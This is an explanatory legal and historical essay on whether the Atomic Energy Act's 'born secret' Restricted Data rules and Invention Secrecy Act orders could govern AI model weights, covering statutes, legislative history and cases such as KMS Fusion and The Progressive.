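# Nuclear Restricted Data and Patent Secrecy Orders as Models for Controlling AI Weights

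## What are Restricted Data, patent secrecy orders and model weights?

Restricted Data and patent secrecy orders let the US federal government keep technical information secret, even when a private person or company produced it. Restricted Data is a category in the Atomic Energy Act that covers information on nuclear weapons and nuclear material. Secrecy orders come from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and apply to inventions for which someone has sought a patent. Lawyers and AI researchers have returned to these Cold War statutes because of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model and alter it. If a model has learned enough physics and engineering to help someone build a nuclear weapon, a government may want to keep the file secret.

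### Ordinary classification and its limits

Most official secrets in the United States rest on an executive order, a directive from the president to the agencies, rather than on either statute. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, from September 2026, criticizes the almost exclusive use of executive orders to govern classification and names nuclear weapons information as the most notable exception. President Obama signed the order, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009, and the White House's *21st Century Government* page reproduces it. The Energy Department's rule on nuclear secrets, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), still cited the order in July 2026. The rule uses the term "national security information" for information that an official has classified under the order.

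Information must meet four conditions to be classified under the order. First, the decision must be made by an official with "original classification authority". The president and vice president have this authority, as do agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and anyone to whom it has been delegated in writing. Second, the information must be owned, controlled or produced by the government, or produced for it. Third, it must belong to one of eight categories, which include military plans, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and the development of weapons of mass destruction. Fourth, the official must conclude that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage.

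So classification starts with an official's decision, which can then apply to many documents. The official's agency writes the decision into a classification guide, which lists which facts on a subject are secret and at what level, and other employees apply the guide to new documents. In 2017, the last year with usable government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The official also sets a date or event at which secrecy ends. The default is ten years, and the usual maximum is 25. Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret for longer, but the order allows no indefinite classification.

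If a company trains a model with its own staff and money, on text it collected itself, an official who wanted to classify the weights could not, because the government does not own them, did not make or commission them, and does not control them. The subject could fit, since a model that can help with weapon design touches at least two of the eight categories, and the damage would not be hard to describe. The form of the weights would not be an obstacle either, because the order's definition of information applies "regardless of its physical form or characteristics".

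"Control" is the word most open to interpretation, and it is not among the 47 terms the order defines. An official who wanted to stretch the order would presumably start by arguing that some regulatory power over the company amounts to control of its files. That would be hard to argue, since the order's sanctions, such as reprimand, suspension and loss of access, fall on government employees and on contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, all of whom already have a tie to an agency.

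Such a tie does change the answer for weights that a company trains for an agency under contract, because they are information produced for the government. A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. A model that an agency has retrained on its own secret files also seems clearly eligible for classification, but the same company's commercial model is not. In *Governing AI R&D*, an analysis of the lawsuits that AI controls might provoke, Mark and Scher (2025) similarly conclude that no agency has standing authority to classify AI research in general, and that courts would want to see a clear grant of that power from Congress.

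### Two laws that do reach private information

The Atomic Energy Act makes all data in one field, roughly nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use for energy, Restricted Data, which is secret unless the government declassifies it. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of an Oak Ridge National Laboratory history, explains that information within the definition belongs to the category from the moment it originates, whoever originates it. No official has to act first, which is why such information is called "born secret". *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton essay by Zhang and Henderson on how the Act might apply to AI, gives the example of an undergraduate who discovers something alone. In practice, the Energy Department's rule has the Secretary or Deputy Secretary determine in writing whether privately generated information is Restricted Data.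 Executive Order 13526 leaves the whole field to the Act, along with a neighbouring category, Formerly Restricted Data. Despite its name, this is still-classified information, mainly on the military use of nuclear weapons, that officials have moved out of the Restricted Data category. Neither category has an expiry date. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Protecting the Nation's Nuclear Information*, a 1995 pamphlet, contrasts both with national security information on this point, because someone must review a nuclear document before it can be released.

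The Invention Secrecy Act applies to individual patent applications, and its text does not designate any field as secret. Under the U.S. Code section *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, if a defence agency concludes that publishing an application would be detrimental to national security, the Commissioner of Patents must issue a secrecy order, which blocks the patent and forbids disclosure of the invention. This applies even if the government has no property interest in the invention, a reach that the Federation of American Scientists finds remarkable on its *Invention Secrecy* page. The page lists 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The mildest orders prohibit only export and let the owner disclose the invention for legitimate business purposes, while the strictest require secure storage and prohibit all disclosure.

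The two laws take effect at different points. Suppose an inventor with no government ties works out a new point about nuclear bomb design and writes it in a notebook. Under the Act's terms, the notebook contains Restricted Data as soon as she writes it down. If another inventor with no government ties designs a better radar antenna, neither law restricts him until he applies for a patent, and then only if an agency reviews the application and objects.

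### What weights are

Weights are harder to categorize than a notebook or a patent application because nobody can read them. A language model is a long calculation that turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are the numbers the calculation multiplies by, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more.

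A model's weights start out random. During training, a computer feeds the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of these comparisons, the predictions are good. Developers usually train the model further, for instance on examples of helpful answers, and then save the weights in a file.

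No one copies the training text into that file, but the file can still retain knowledge from it, as a much simpler calculation shows. A statistician who fits a straight line to a thousand measurements keeps two numbers, the slope and the height at which the line starts. She can throw the measurements away and still use the line to make fair estimates of them and of values that nobody measured. Training a language model is the same general kind of curve-fitting, with an enormously more flexible curve. The file can't hold a complete copy of the text because it is far too small. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills about 140 gigabytes, whereas the text used to train a model of that size can run to tens of terabytes.

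Models can recite, more or less word for word, passages that occurred often in their training material, such as famous speeches. But a search of the model's weights file for the words of a speech would find nothing. The words appear only when someone runs the model and asks for them. Technical knowledge is similar, but a model may also put together an answer from many documents, none of which contained it.

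Classification law already addresses part of this problem. Executive Order 13526 lets an official classify a compilation of individually public facts if together they reveal a further connection that itself deserves protection. A reviewer can read a compilation on paper and work out what the facts reveal together, but can't read a file of weights this way because it is a long list of numbers. Researchers can trace some pieces of knowledge to particular parts of a network, but they can't produce anything close to a full inventory, so in practice the reviewer must question the model and judge its answers.

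### Open and closed release

Developers offer models to the public in two main ways. With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the company controls. Users send requests through a website or an API (a channel for requests from other software) and get text back, but never receive the weights. The company can therefore filter requests and answers, keep logs, close an account, or turn the model off. According to the digital-rights group EFF, Anthropic shut down its Mythos and Fable models in 2026 to comply with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them.

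An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Users can then run it on a computer of their choice, without any connection to the developer, and train it further. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain questions and may have attached conditions in a licence, but, unlike a developer that offers access through an API, it does not operate the system that answers users' questions. Zhang and Henderson base much of their legal analysis on this difference, since filtering is extremely difficult once the weights are public. Mark and Scher also treat API access and the release of weights as separate points at which a regulator could intervene, with training as an earlier one.

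The distinction between open and closed weights is not perfectly clean, because closed weights are still a file that an employee could leak or an intruder could steal. A company may also place copies with a cloud provider or a customer under contract. But as long as the weights have not leaked, few parties hold them, and somebody could in principle list every holder.

Once the weights are published, nothing on that list remains possible. Each download is a complete working copy, and anyone who has one can make more at almost no cost, in any country. The developer can delete the original page and a court can order an American website to take the file down, but neither step removes the copies on other people's drives. If someone releases a model with nuclear secrets in its weights, Zhang and Henderson write, it is "permanently in the wild". A closed model can do lasting harm too, since nobody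 can make a user forget an answer, but the company can stop the model from giving more answers.

The older secrecy rules fit published model weights badly. Under Executive Order 13526, for example, an agency that has declassified and released information may make it secret again only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the material without drawing undue attention to it. An archivist might be able to do that with a folder in a reading room, but no one could do it with a file that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

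A secrecy rule for weights would therefore do most of its good only if it took effect before release. That timing raises a legal problem, because a government ban on speech before publication is a prior restraint, and Mark and Scher describe the classic form as presumptively unconstitutional. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but courts have not yet settled how far it protects software.

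### Existing law and new law

These statutes raise two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the Atomic Energy Act or the Invention Secrecy Act already covers a particular model's weights, which depends on statutory wording from the 1950s and on what the model can do. Zhang and Henderson address this question when they suggest that a model might be born secret. The second is whether Congress should pass a new AI law modeled on either statute. Mark and Scher mostly address this second question. They treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, and do not claim that it already gives anyone the power to do so.

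Whether these laws already cover model weights is a separate question from whether a new law should copy them. Even if the Atomic Energy Act covered every model with a dangerous grasp of bomb physics, it would not cover a model that was dangerous because of what it could do in biology or in breaking into computers, so the case for a new law would remain open. Equally, weights might fall outside both statutes only because of wording that a competent drafter could easily fix. A law can also apply to weights and still be a poor one to copy. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Act may already reach AI models, but they end by asking whether restricting information is the right tool at all if ordinary people come to have models that can reconstruct the secrets.

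## How does the Atomic Energy Act make private information secret from the start?

Whether weights could be Restricted Data depends first on a definition, because the Atomic Energy Act creates its secrets by defining them. Section 11y of the Act, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page reproduces, applies the name to "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons"
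- the "production of special nuclear material", which mainly means plutonium and enriched uranium
- the "use of special nuclear material in the production of energy", as in a power reactor

The definition has one exception, for data that the government has "declassified or removed from the Restricted Data category" under section 142.

Under the born-secret reading, all data on the three subjects is Restricted Data, whoever produced it, unless the government has released it. A private physicist's new idea about weapon design is therefore Restricted Data, since nobody has had a chance to declassify it.

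Declassification works by topic rather than by document, though. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) reprints a 1956 statement to Congress by K. E. Fields, general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, which then administered the Act. Fields said that once the Commission had released an area of information, anything people later developed in that area was not born secret. An engineer who improves on a fully declassified process therefore creates no secret.

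The category's reach also depends on the Act's other definitions. *The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of the U.S. Code that contains the Act, defines "design" to include drawings and specifications, the information in them, and the research data behind that information. An "atomic weapon" is a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to be a weapon, a prototype or a test device, or to help develop one. A missile that carries the weapon does not count if it is a separable part. The Act does not define "concerning," which is very broad if read literally. Mary Cheh, a law professor whose 1980 article the House committee reprinted, thought it would cover studies of cancer among workers at nuclear plants.

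The definitions also come with an instruction to find Congress's intent in "the words or phrases used in the definitions". This strengthens the case for reading "all data" literally, since most objections to that reading rely on other parts of the Act or on what members of Congress seem to have had in mind.

### The Acts of 1946 and 1954

The bill that became the first Atomic Energy Act originally had no category of Restricted Data. Senator Brien McMahon introduced it in December 1945 with a section called "Dissemination of Information", which favoured the free spread of basic science. The new Commission could have restricted related technical information, but only within the meaning of the Espionage Act, the 1917 law against spying. Richard Hewlett, then the Energy Department's chief historian, explains how this changed in a study printed with the House committee's report. In early 1946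 Americans learned of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, and Secretary of War Robert Patterson told the senators that the Espionage Act had gaps. McMahon's committee renamed the section "Control of Information" and added the definition of Restricted Data. Quist adds a more practical reason. Basic science was hard to separate from technical information, and Congress came to see atomic weapons, power and science as largely inseparable.

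At the time, "all data" fairly described what the government already had in its files. The wartime Manhattan Project had kept everything about the bomb secret, including its own existence, and the 1946 Act continued the government's monopoly. Hewlett thinks the definition simply recognized that this information was already secret and would stay secret until the Commission acted. The House wanted even more control than the Senate did. Its members proposed returning the whole project to the military for five years, and the bill survived one motion to send it back to committee by nine votes.

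By 1953 American companies wanted to develop reactors, and other countries were developing nuclear technology of their own. President Eisenhower asked Congress in February 1954 to revise the law, and Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which remains in force with amendments. The Act let companies see some Restricted Data if they agreed to follow the Commission's security rules. Hewlett calls the information provisions essentially unchanged, but some changes in wording matter for private work. The 1946 definition covered the "manufacture or utilization" of atomic weapons, and the 1954 definition added "design". Under the old wording, someone who had worked out a design with no plan to build anything could at least have argued that it concerned neither manufacture nor use, but the new wording rules out that argument.

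Congress also relaxed the test for releasing information. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could release data only if publication would not adversely affect the common defence and security. Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar committee on atomic energy, told Congress in 1953 that this was an "almost impossible burden", presumably because nearly any technical fact is of some use to a rival. Since 1954 the test has been whether publication would create "undue risk", which lets officials accept some risk for benefits such as better civilian reactors. The agency must apply this test from time to time and declassify whatever passes. An earlier version of the House bill would have gone further by ending secrecy after three years unless officials specifically found that defence and security required more time, but Congress did not enact that clause.

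Both Acts also contained a policy favouring scientific exchange. Under the current U.S. Code, officials should permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information on atomic energy, so that people can freely exchange ideas and criticism. The notes to that section of the Code record a similar provision in the 1946 Act. However, officials are to follow this principle only so far as it is consistent with protecting Restricted Data, and it does not appear to give any scientist a right to publish.

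### Did Congress mean to include private work?

The Commission's lawyers saw the problem early and consulted the Justice Department in the summer of 1947. Attorney General Tom Clark answered that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic development, "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise". He admitted that applying the law to private work was "not lacking in difficulties", and suggested an amendment to make clear that the source of the information did not matter. The Commission sent his letter to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Commission, but no further action followed.

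For more than a decade the question was mostly theoretical, because companies worked with Restricted Data under contracts or access permits that bound them to the Commission's rules. Critics in the 1950s generally accepted that atomic data was born secret and asked Congress to change the law. Ruebhausen wanted the data to be "born free", except for specific categories defined by Congress, such as weapons data, and anything else the Commission had positive reasons to withhold. In 1956 an advisory panel under Robert McKinney recommended limiting the born-secret concept to nuclear weapons. The Commission objected that this plan would move decisions about sensitive reactor technology from a civilian agency to the military. Congress did not change the definition.

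The legal argument became serious in the 1960s, when the Commission drafted a regulation, Part 26, that would have required a permit to disseminate privately developed Restricted Data. The draft that staff presented in July 1964 stated openly, for the first time, that the definition of Restricted Data covered information from any person, including someone who had never taken part in government atomic work.

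Wayne Barrett, of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, doubted that the Act gave the government control over private information. He thought Congress would have mentioned such a drastic step, and he found no grant of that power in the Act. Section 141, on controlling Restricted Data, was only a statement of policy. Section 145 required contractors and licensees to promise to deny access to Restricted Data to anyone without a security investigation, which implied that the Commission had no such control where there was no contract or licence. Section 161(i) allowed regulations to protect Restricted Data that a person had "received" in connection with an activity authorized under the Act, and a private inventor has not received anything. Barrett conceded that the definition of Restricted Data by itself, and two of the criminal provisions, could be read to cover private information.

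Franklin Parks, the Commission lawyer who replied, admitted that these arguments had "substantial merit". He relied mainly on history, arguing that Congress in 1946 had been preoccupied with "the secret of the bomb", so it made no sense to pick apart the information provisions one at a time. He also cited section 161(p), a general power to make regulations that carry out the Act's purposes. Hewlett, who had access to the correspondence, concludes that Parks did not strictly refute Barrett but placed the rule in a historical context that made its authority look better.

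The Commission published the proposal for comment in 1967, and the New York City bar's atomic energy committee criticized it. The Commission relied mainly on the definition not being expressly limited to government data, which the committee called "fragile support" for such a restriction on private people. The committee also argued that private data had not been a clearly identified issue in 1946 or 1954, because private research of possible military significance started later.

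The argument from timing is weaker than it looks, because the senators who wrote the 1946 Act had reason to know that private people could produce dangerous information. Patterson complained in 1946, among other things, that the Espionage Act did not cover militarily valuable information "discovered or developed by private persons". Some of the first American atomic secrets also came from outside the government. Quist describes how Leo Szilard and other physicists, most of them at universities, began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940. By that June the physicist Gregory Breit was running a committee that reviewed such papers before publication, with no urging from officials. Still, the senators' knowledge of the gap does not show that they decided to close it, and neither side in the dispute found a passage that clearly showed Congress meant "all data" to include a private person's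 own ideas.

The commissioners looked at yet another version of Part 26 in January 1969. They were still unsure of the legal position and sent the questions out for further study, and the Commission never issued the rule.

Cheh's article takes a middle position. It accepts that the definition is broad enough to include private data, but finds considerable evidence that Congress thought of Restricted Data as information the government owned and controlled. It also relies on *Greene v. McElroy*, a 1959 Supreme Court decision that requires the government to have explicit authority for constitutionally doubtful actions. Cheh argues that even if the Act does cover private data, only its criminal provisions apply to that data, not its security-clearance rules. The Energy Department defended the born-secret concept, telling the House subcommittee in June 1980 that nuclear proliferation and terrorism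 made it as vital as it had been after the war.

The government has the better argument on the text alone. The main criminal provision supports its reading by covering "whoever" has Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully". The best evidence against the government is how little the Act provides for a private person who creates Restricted Data. Congress gave outsiders some thought, since the Act's patent provisions require inventors to report certain atomic discoveries. But the Act offers the physicist with the new idea no permit to apply for and no procedure for getting an answer about it. Part 26 would have created a permit, but the Commission had difficulty finding authority for it, which suggests that Congress designed the system for the government's own laboratories and contractors.

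### Crimes and injunctions

The definition itself carries no penalty. The main offence, in section 2274 of the U.S. Code, is communicating, transmitting or disclosing certain things to any other person. These include documents, photographs, sketches, instruments, appliances and "information". The list also includes "model", which presumably meant a physical replica in 1954 but now raises the question of whether it could cover an AI model.

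The offence covers objects "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data as well as Restricted Data itself. For example, a machined part with no writing on it could incorporate a secret dimension, and a long report could involve Restricted Data because of a single paragraph. Cheh concluded that communicating includes publishing in a newspaper or magazine, although the section does not mention publication. Witnesses and members of Congress had used the two words interchangeably in the hearings.

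Section 2274 has two versions of the offence, which differ in the speaker's state of mind. Separate provisions cover people who acquire Restricted Data and insiders who leak it, the latter under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*. Another section adds civil penalties for companies and others that have agreements with the Energy Department.

| Section | Who is liable | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
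|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a), communicating | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to any foreign nation | Life in prison, or a term of years and a $100,000 fine |
| 2274(b), communicating | Anyone | Reason to believe someone will use the data to bring about either result | Ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| 2275, acquiring | Anyone | The same intent as in 2274(a) | The same as in 2274(a) |
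| 2277, disclosing to an unauthorized person | Present and former officials, contractors and licensees, and their employees | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data and the recipient has no authorization | A $12,500 fine |
| 2282b, breaking security rules | Parties to Energy Department agreements and subagreements | None stated | A $100,000 civil penalty for each violation |

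So an insider can commit an offence merely by telling the wrong person. Someone with no government ties must at least have reason to believe that the data will help a foreign nation or hurt the United States. If the physicist discusses her idea with a colleague and has no reason to believe this, she commits no crime under section 2274, even if the idea is Restricted Data. The provision on acquiring data is narrower still, since a person who obtains Restricted Data out of curiosity lacks the necessary intent.

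The amount of protection this gives is debatable. "Any foreign nation" includes allies, and the advantage does not have to be military. Cheh thought a foreign government might gain an advantage just by learning what the United States knew or by having its own knowledge confirmed, and that a publisher would usually have reason to expect this. Proving a defendant's state of mind to a jury is harder. Paul McCloskey, a congressman and former prosecutor who took part in the 1980 hearings, reported and shared the view of Justice Department and FBI witnesses that there was little hope of convicting private citizens, because twelve jurors would have to agree on it beyond a reasonable doubt.

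An insider commits an offense only if they know, or have reason to believe, that the data is Restricted Data. Section 2274 has no matching phrase, which leaves open whether the same requirement applies there. A court might well infer it, since a person can hardly intend harm through a secret without some idea of its importance.

Congress has changed the penalties several times. In 1954, disclosure with harmful intent carried a maximum penalty of death, if the jury recommended it. Congress removed the death penalty in 1969. In 1999, it raised the fine for the intent offence from $20,000 to $100,000 and the fine for the lesser offence from $10,000 to $500,000. A year later, it cut that second fine to $50,000 and backdated the cut, apparently to correct a mistake.

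Under section 2280 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General may go to court when the Commission judges that a person has violated the Act or is about to. If the Commission shows this, the court may issue a temporary or permanent order to stop the violation. This power covers any violation of the Act or its regulations, and most of the provisions concern materials and facilities rather than speech. But by combining it with section 2274, the government can ask a judge to ban a publication in advance, as it did against *The Progressive* magazine in 1979. Cheh found no sign that Congress knew the two sections could be combined this way.

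For a secrecy law, the combination of injunctions and a "reason to believe" standard matters more than the prison terms. A prosecutor has to prove the defendant's state of mind, usually after the information is out. A government lawyer seeking an injunction still has to show that a violation is coming, including that the author has reason to believe disclosure would cause harm, but needs no jury and no proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Officials can also give the author that reason by warning that an article would help foreign weapons programmes, which makes it difficult for the author to claim there was none.

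### How information leaves the category and how it can return

The Energy Department now decides what counts as Restricted Data and writes the classification guides, though the statute still refers to "the Commission", which Congress abolished in a 1974 law. The Act has no grades of secrecy, but by 1978 the Department was applying the three levels of ordinary classification (top secret, secret and confidential) to Restricted Data according to its sensitivity.

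Declassification usually applies to whole subjects. When the Commission took over from the Army in January 1947, it had hundreds of thousands of wartime documents to review, and it released little for more than a year. In August 1948 it lifted the restrictions on mathematics, instruments, and research in the physical and biological sciences, except for work that involved fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. Research on uranium, plutonium and reactors therefore stayed secret. Later decisions released much more. Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, testified in 1957 that the Commission had begun by releasing data "by the spoonful" and had moved on to the shovelful.

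People have long disagreed over whether a fact can stop being Restricted Data without an official decision. The definition excludes only data that officials have declassified or removed under section 142, which suggests that data stays restricted even if it leaks or an outsider discovers it independently. McCloskey argued that the government declassifies a fact whenever it publishes it, even by putting a document on the shelves of a public library. Floyd Abrams, a press lawyer, told the House subcommittee that he favoured amending the Act to exclude information in the public domain, judged by how widely people knew it, whatever its source. The present wording fits the official view better than either of theirs, but it allows a fact to be common knowledge among physicists and still legally secret.

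Section 2162 of the U.S. Code has a separate procedure for data about the military use of weapons. The Energy Department must remove data from the Restricted Data category if it and the Defense Department jointly decide that the data relates primarily to the use of atomic weapons and that the system for defence information can protect it adequately. The data then becomes Formerly Restricted Data, which the government may share with another country only under a formal agreement for cooperation. Before it can be published, the two departments must agree that publication carries no unreasonable risk, and the president decides if they disagree. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence have a similar joint power over information on other countries' atomic programmes.

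Until January 2013, section 2162 did not let the departments return information to the Restricted Data category once it had been removed. Congress then gave them the power to return weapon-design information. To do so, they must jointly find that the reasons for removing it have ended or weakened, that the Restricted Data rules would protect it more appropriately, and that the change serves national security. Congress added a parallel power for information on foreign programmes.

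This power applies only to information that the departments moved into another protected category, where it has remained secret. The 2013 amendment does not allow the Energy Department to make design information Restricted Data again once the department has fully declassified and published it.

Old government files due for release under an executive order may contain nuclear data that the order does not govern. A law reproduced on the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions* page requires the Energy Secretary and the Archivist to plan for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data in such records.

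### Why an outsider cannot look up what is secret

An employee with a clearance can check whether a fact is secret in a classification guide, which the U.S. Code describes as issued "for the guidance of those in the atomic energy program". Someone outside the program has only the three subjects in the definition, which are far too broad to be of much use because they include a great deal that the government has released. To know whether a new idea is Restricted Data, she would have to know exactly where the released areas end. A public list detailed enough to show this would reveal much of what the law protects. Kenyon told Congress in 1957 that nobody outside the Commission's declassification division "knows with certainty what is declassified and what is not".

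To ask the government whether her idea is secret, the physicist would have to disclose it, and an official who called it secret would also be suggesting that it was correct. Perhaps partly for that reason, the government had a policy of "no comment" on articles about weapon design. The House committee mentions this policy in its list of questions left over from *The Progressive* case. As McCloskey understood the Energy Department's position, it could not review private citizens' work in advance and still do its basic job.

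Under its present rule, the Department can settle a particular case with a written determination if someone asks for one. An author who has not asked must judge from the open literature what can be published, and may well leave out more than the law requires. Kenyon thought that outsiders in his day dared to publish only "what they know to be stale".

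## When has the government applied Restricted Data rules to private work?

Because the Commission never issued Part 26, it had no rule written for people who produced Restricted Data entirely on their own. Often it asked for cooperation. In 1950 it objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe for *Scientific American*. The magazine reluctantly changed the article and burned 3,000 copies it had already printed. Most later cases also ended in some kind of bargain. The main exception is the government's 1979 lawsuit against *The Progressive*.

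### Gas centrifuges and access permits

In 1960 several American companies asked the Atomic Energy Commission about developing the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium for reactors or weapons. According to Hewlett's history, in the report of the House Committee on Government Operations, private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, so refusing the request would have left the American companies behind in a market the government wanted them to win. But if centrifuges worked well, a country might be able to make bomb material cheaply, in small plants that were easy to hide.

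Companies could already see some Restricted Data through access permits, under a regulation called Part 25, and the Commission decided to extend the permits to centrifuge data. A centrifuge permit holder would have to give the Commission all the technical data it produced and license its inventions to the government for a royalty. The staff then noticed that none of these terms would apply to a company that did not want to see the Commission's data, because it would not need a permit.

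In November 1960 the staff proposed applying the terms to such companies anyway, though they admitted that the Commission did not normally take private firms' proprietary information. The version published in December was vague on this point. Several companies asked why their work needed to be secret and what right the Commission had to their data. The Commission responded by adding that the terms applied "irrespective of whether access to the Commission's Restricted Data information is desired", and the rule took effect on April 20, 1961. For centrifuges, an access permit had become closer to a permit to do one's own research. The Commission never said outright that private centrifuge work would produce Restricted Data, but the rule made sense only on that assumption.

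By 1963 the Commission's staff was worried again that some companies were developing equipment for purposes unrelated to nuclear technology that could still help someone make weapons material. A few of these companies had contracts abroad. These worries led to Part 26. While drafting it, the staff considered banning private people from sharing or receiving centrifuge data, but rejected the ban because it would raise "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking property without compensation. The Commission showed its draft privately to the Atomic Industrial Forum, which represented utilities and equipment makers. The Forum worried mostly that the Commission would let competitors learn trade secrets, and the staff rewrote the draft to meet each of its objections. The Justice Department eventually accepted a version on the condition that the staff remove specific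 references to criminal penalties.

Hewlett mentions no company that defied the 1961 rule or challenged it in court. That is weak evidence that the rule was lawful, since a company hoping to enrich uranium would have needed the Commission's licence for its plant anyway and had little to gain from opposing the rule.

### KMS Fusion

Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, had consulted at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1953 and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. In 1968 the Commission sent him to a conference in Novosibirsk on new approaches to fusion, then gave him a grant to study whether lasers could start fusion reactions, a possible source of power. His calculations gave much better results than he had expected. He took the idea to KMS Industries, a Michigan company whose head, Keeve "Kip" Siegel, was known as a risk taker.

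Brueckner told the government about the work in October 1969, and officials ordered him and Siegel to suspend it immediately, according to the science magazine Scienceline (2015). The officials thought the idea was too close to the hydrogen bomb and that Brueckner was trying to profit from what he had learned as a government contractor. In *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008), Brueckner said he had gone to the Commission's director of classification, who advised him to protect his position by applying for patents. After the order to stop, he and Siegel took their case to the commissioners, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, decided to let the company proceed. Brueckner remembered a delay of only a few months and thought the Commission had been strict but fair. Wellerstein, a historian who had read the correspondence, notes that letters from the time give a different impression.

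The Commission used no-fund contracts, under which a company received no money but accepted the security rules. Two years earlier, its General Counsel had considered a regulation that would force private people into such contracts. He called it "very unorthodox" because governments normally direct people instead of bargaining with them. Without Part 26, the Commission went back to bargaining with companies for these contracts.

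Secrecy still hurt the company. Brueckner applied for a patent on fusion fuel pellets in July 1970, and a secrecy order covered the application from that October until October 1974. The Patent Office also rejected his claims because it considered the invention useful solely in an atomic weapon, which the Act makes unpatentable. The Energy Department supported Brueckner on appeal and he won in 1980, but the patent did not issue until October 1981. The Commission was also deciding what KMS could publish while its own laboratories competed with the company. In 1972, scientists at the government's Livermore laboratory published a paper on laser fusion containing points that secrecy had kept out of Brueckner's own papers. He told Wellerstein that this had upset him.

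Brueckner had begun the work on a Commission grant, although the case is often told as the government seizing a private invention. He also conceded to Wellerstein that his knowledge of the hydrogen bomb had in some way affected his early designs. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, has said that the laboratory was studying the same subject by about 1960. The Commission could therefore argue that Brueckner had received Restricted Data from the government, an argument it could not have made about a physicist who had never held a clearance.

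KMS Fusion, the subsidiary that did the work, announced in 1974 that it had produced neutrons from fusion, but it never came close to a working reactor. Siegel died while testifying to Congress in 1975. *The Participation of KMS Fusion, Inc* (1978), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, found that the company had fully complied with contracts it signed with the government in 1976 and 1977. By then KMS Fusion, which had begun as a private competitor to the national laboratories, was a contractor in the federal laser fusion programme.

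### Two student papers

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a physics paper that outlined a design for an atomic bomb using unclassified sources. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised it, and newspapers made Phillips briefly famous as the "A-Bomb Kid". There is only poor evidence for the claim, common in popular accounts, that the government classified the paper. Officials did not take Phillips to court, and he published a book about the episode in 1978. In 1980 McCloskey drew up a list for the House Committee on Government Operations of private citizens and government scientists whose writings the Energy Department had classified. Phillips is not on it, though McCloskey did not claim that the list was complete.

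The list does include another student, Dmitri Rotow of Harvard. In May 1978 he found a weapons document in the public library at Los Alamos and wrote a paper about its contents, which the Department then classified. A year later he went back to find out for the American Civil Liberties Union how much information on nuclear weapons was publicly available. He copied a second document, and a librarian who saw him at work discovered that officials had declassified it by mistake. People may have mixed up the two students' stories.

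On the born-secret reading, any Restricted Data in Phillips's paper was classified even without an official decision. Phillips and his readers would have learned from such a decision whether the paper contained any, but there is no good evidence that anyone made one.

### *The Progressive* and the compilation argument

*The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had little scientific training and no access to classified files. He read published material and questioned scientists, including some who worked for the government. By late February 1979 he had an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy gave the public a false sense of security.

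According to the findings of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the magazine's managing editor, Samuel Day, had the article delivered to the Energy Department on February 27 with a letter asking it to check the technical accuracy. Reviewers decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On March 1 the Department's general counsel telephoned to ask the magazine not to publish, and the next day Duane Sewell, an assistant secretary, met the editors and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the rest could appear. The magazine's lawyer replied on March 7 that it would publish in full unless the government promptly got a restraining order. The government sued on March 8 and obtained the order on March 9.

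Judge Robert Warren then had to decide whether to turn this emergency order into a preliminary injunction, which would last until a trial. The defendants argued that Morland had merely assembled what any diligent person could find. The government answered that much of the data had never been published. It also argued more broadly that it could classify even public information if, when "drawn together, synthesized and collated", that information threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. On this view, the test was how much more a reader would learn from the new article than from everything before it, even if individual facts were already in the public domain or an official had once declassified them.

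The magazine relied partly on *United States v. Heine*, a wartime case in which an appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry. He had compiled the reports from magazines, handbooks, exhibits and conversations, and the court overturned the conviction because these sources were open to anyone willing to look. But the espionage law in that case had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act's "all data" definition.

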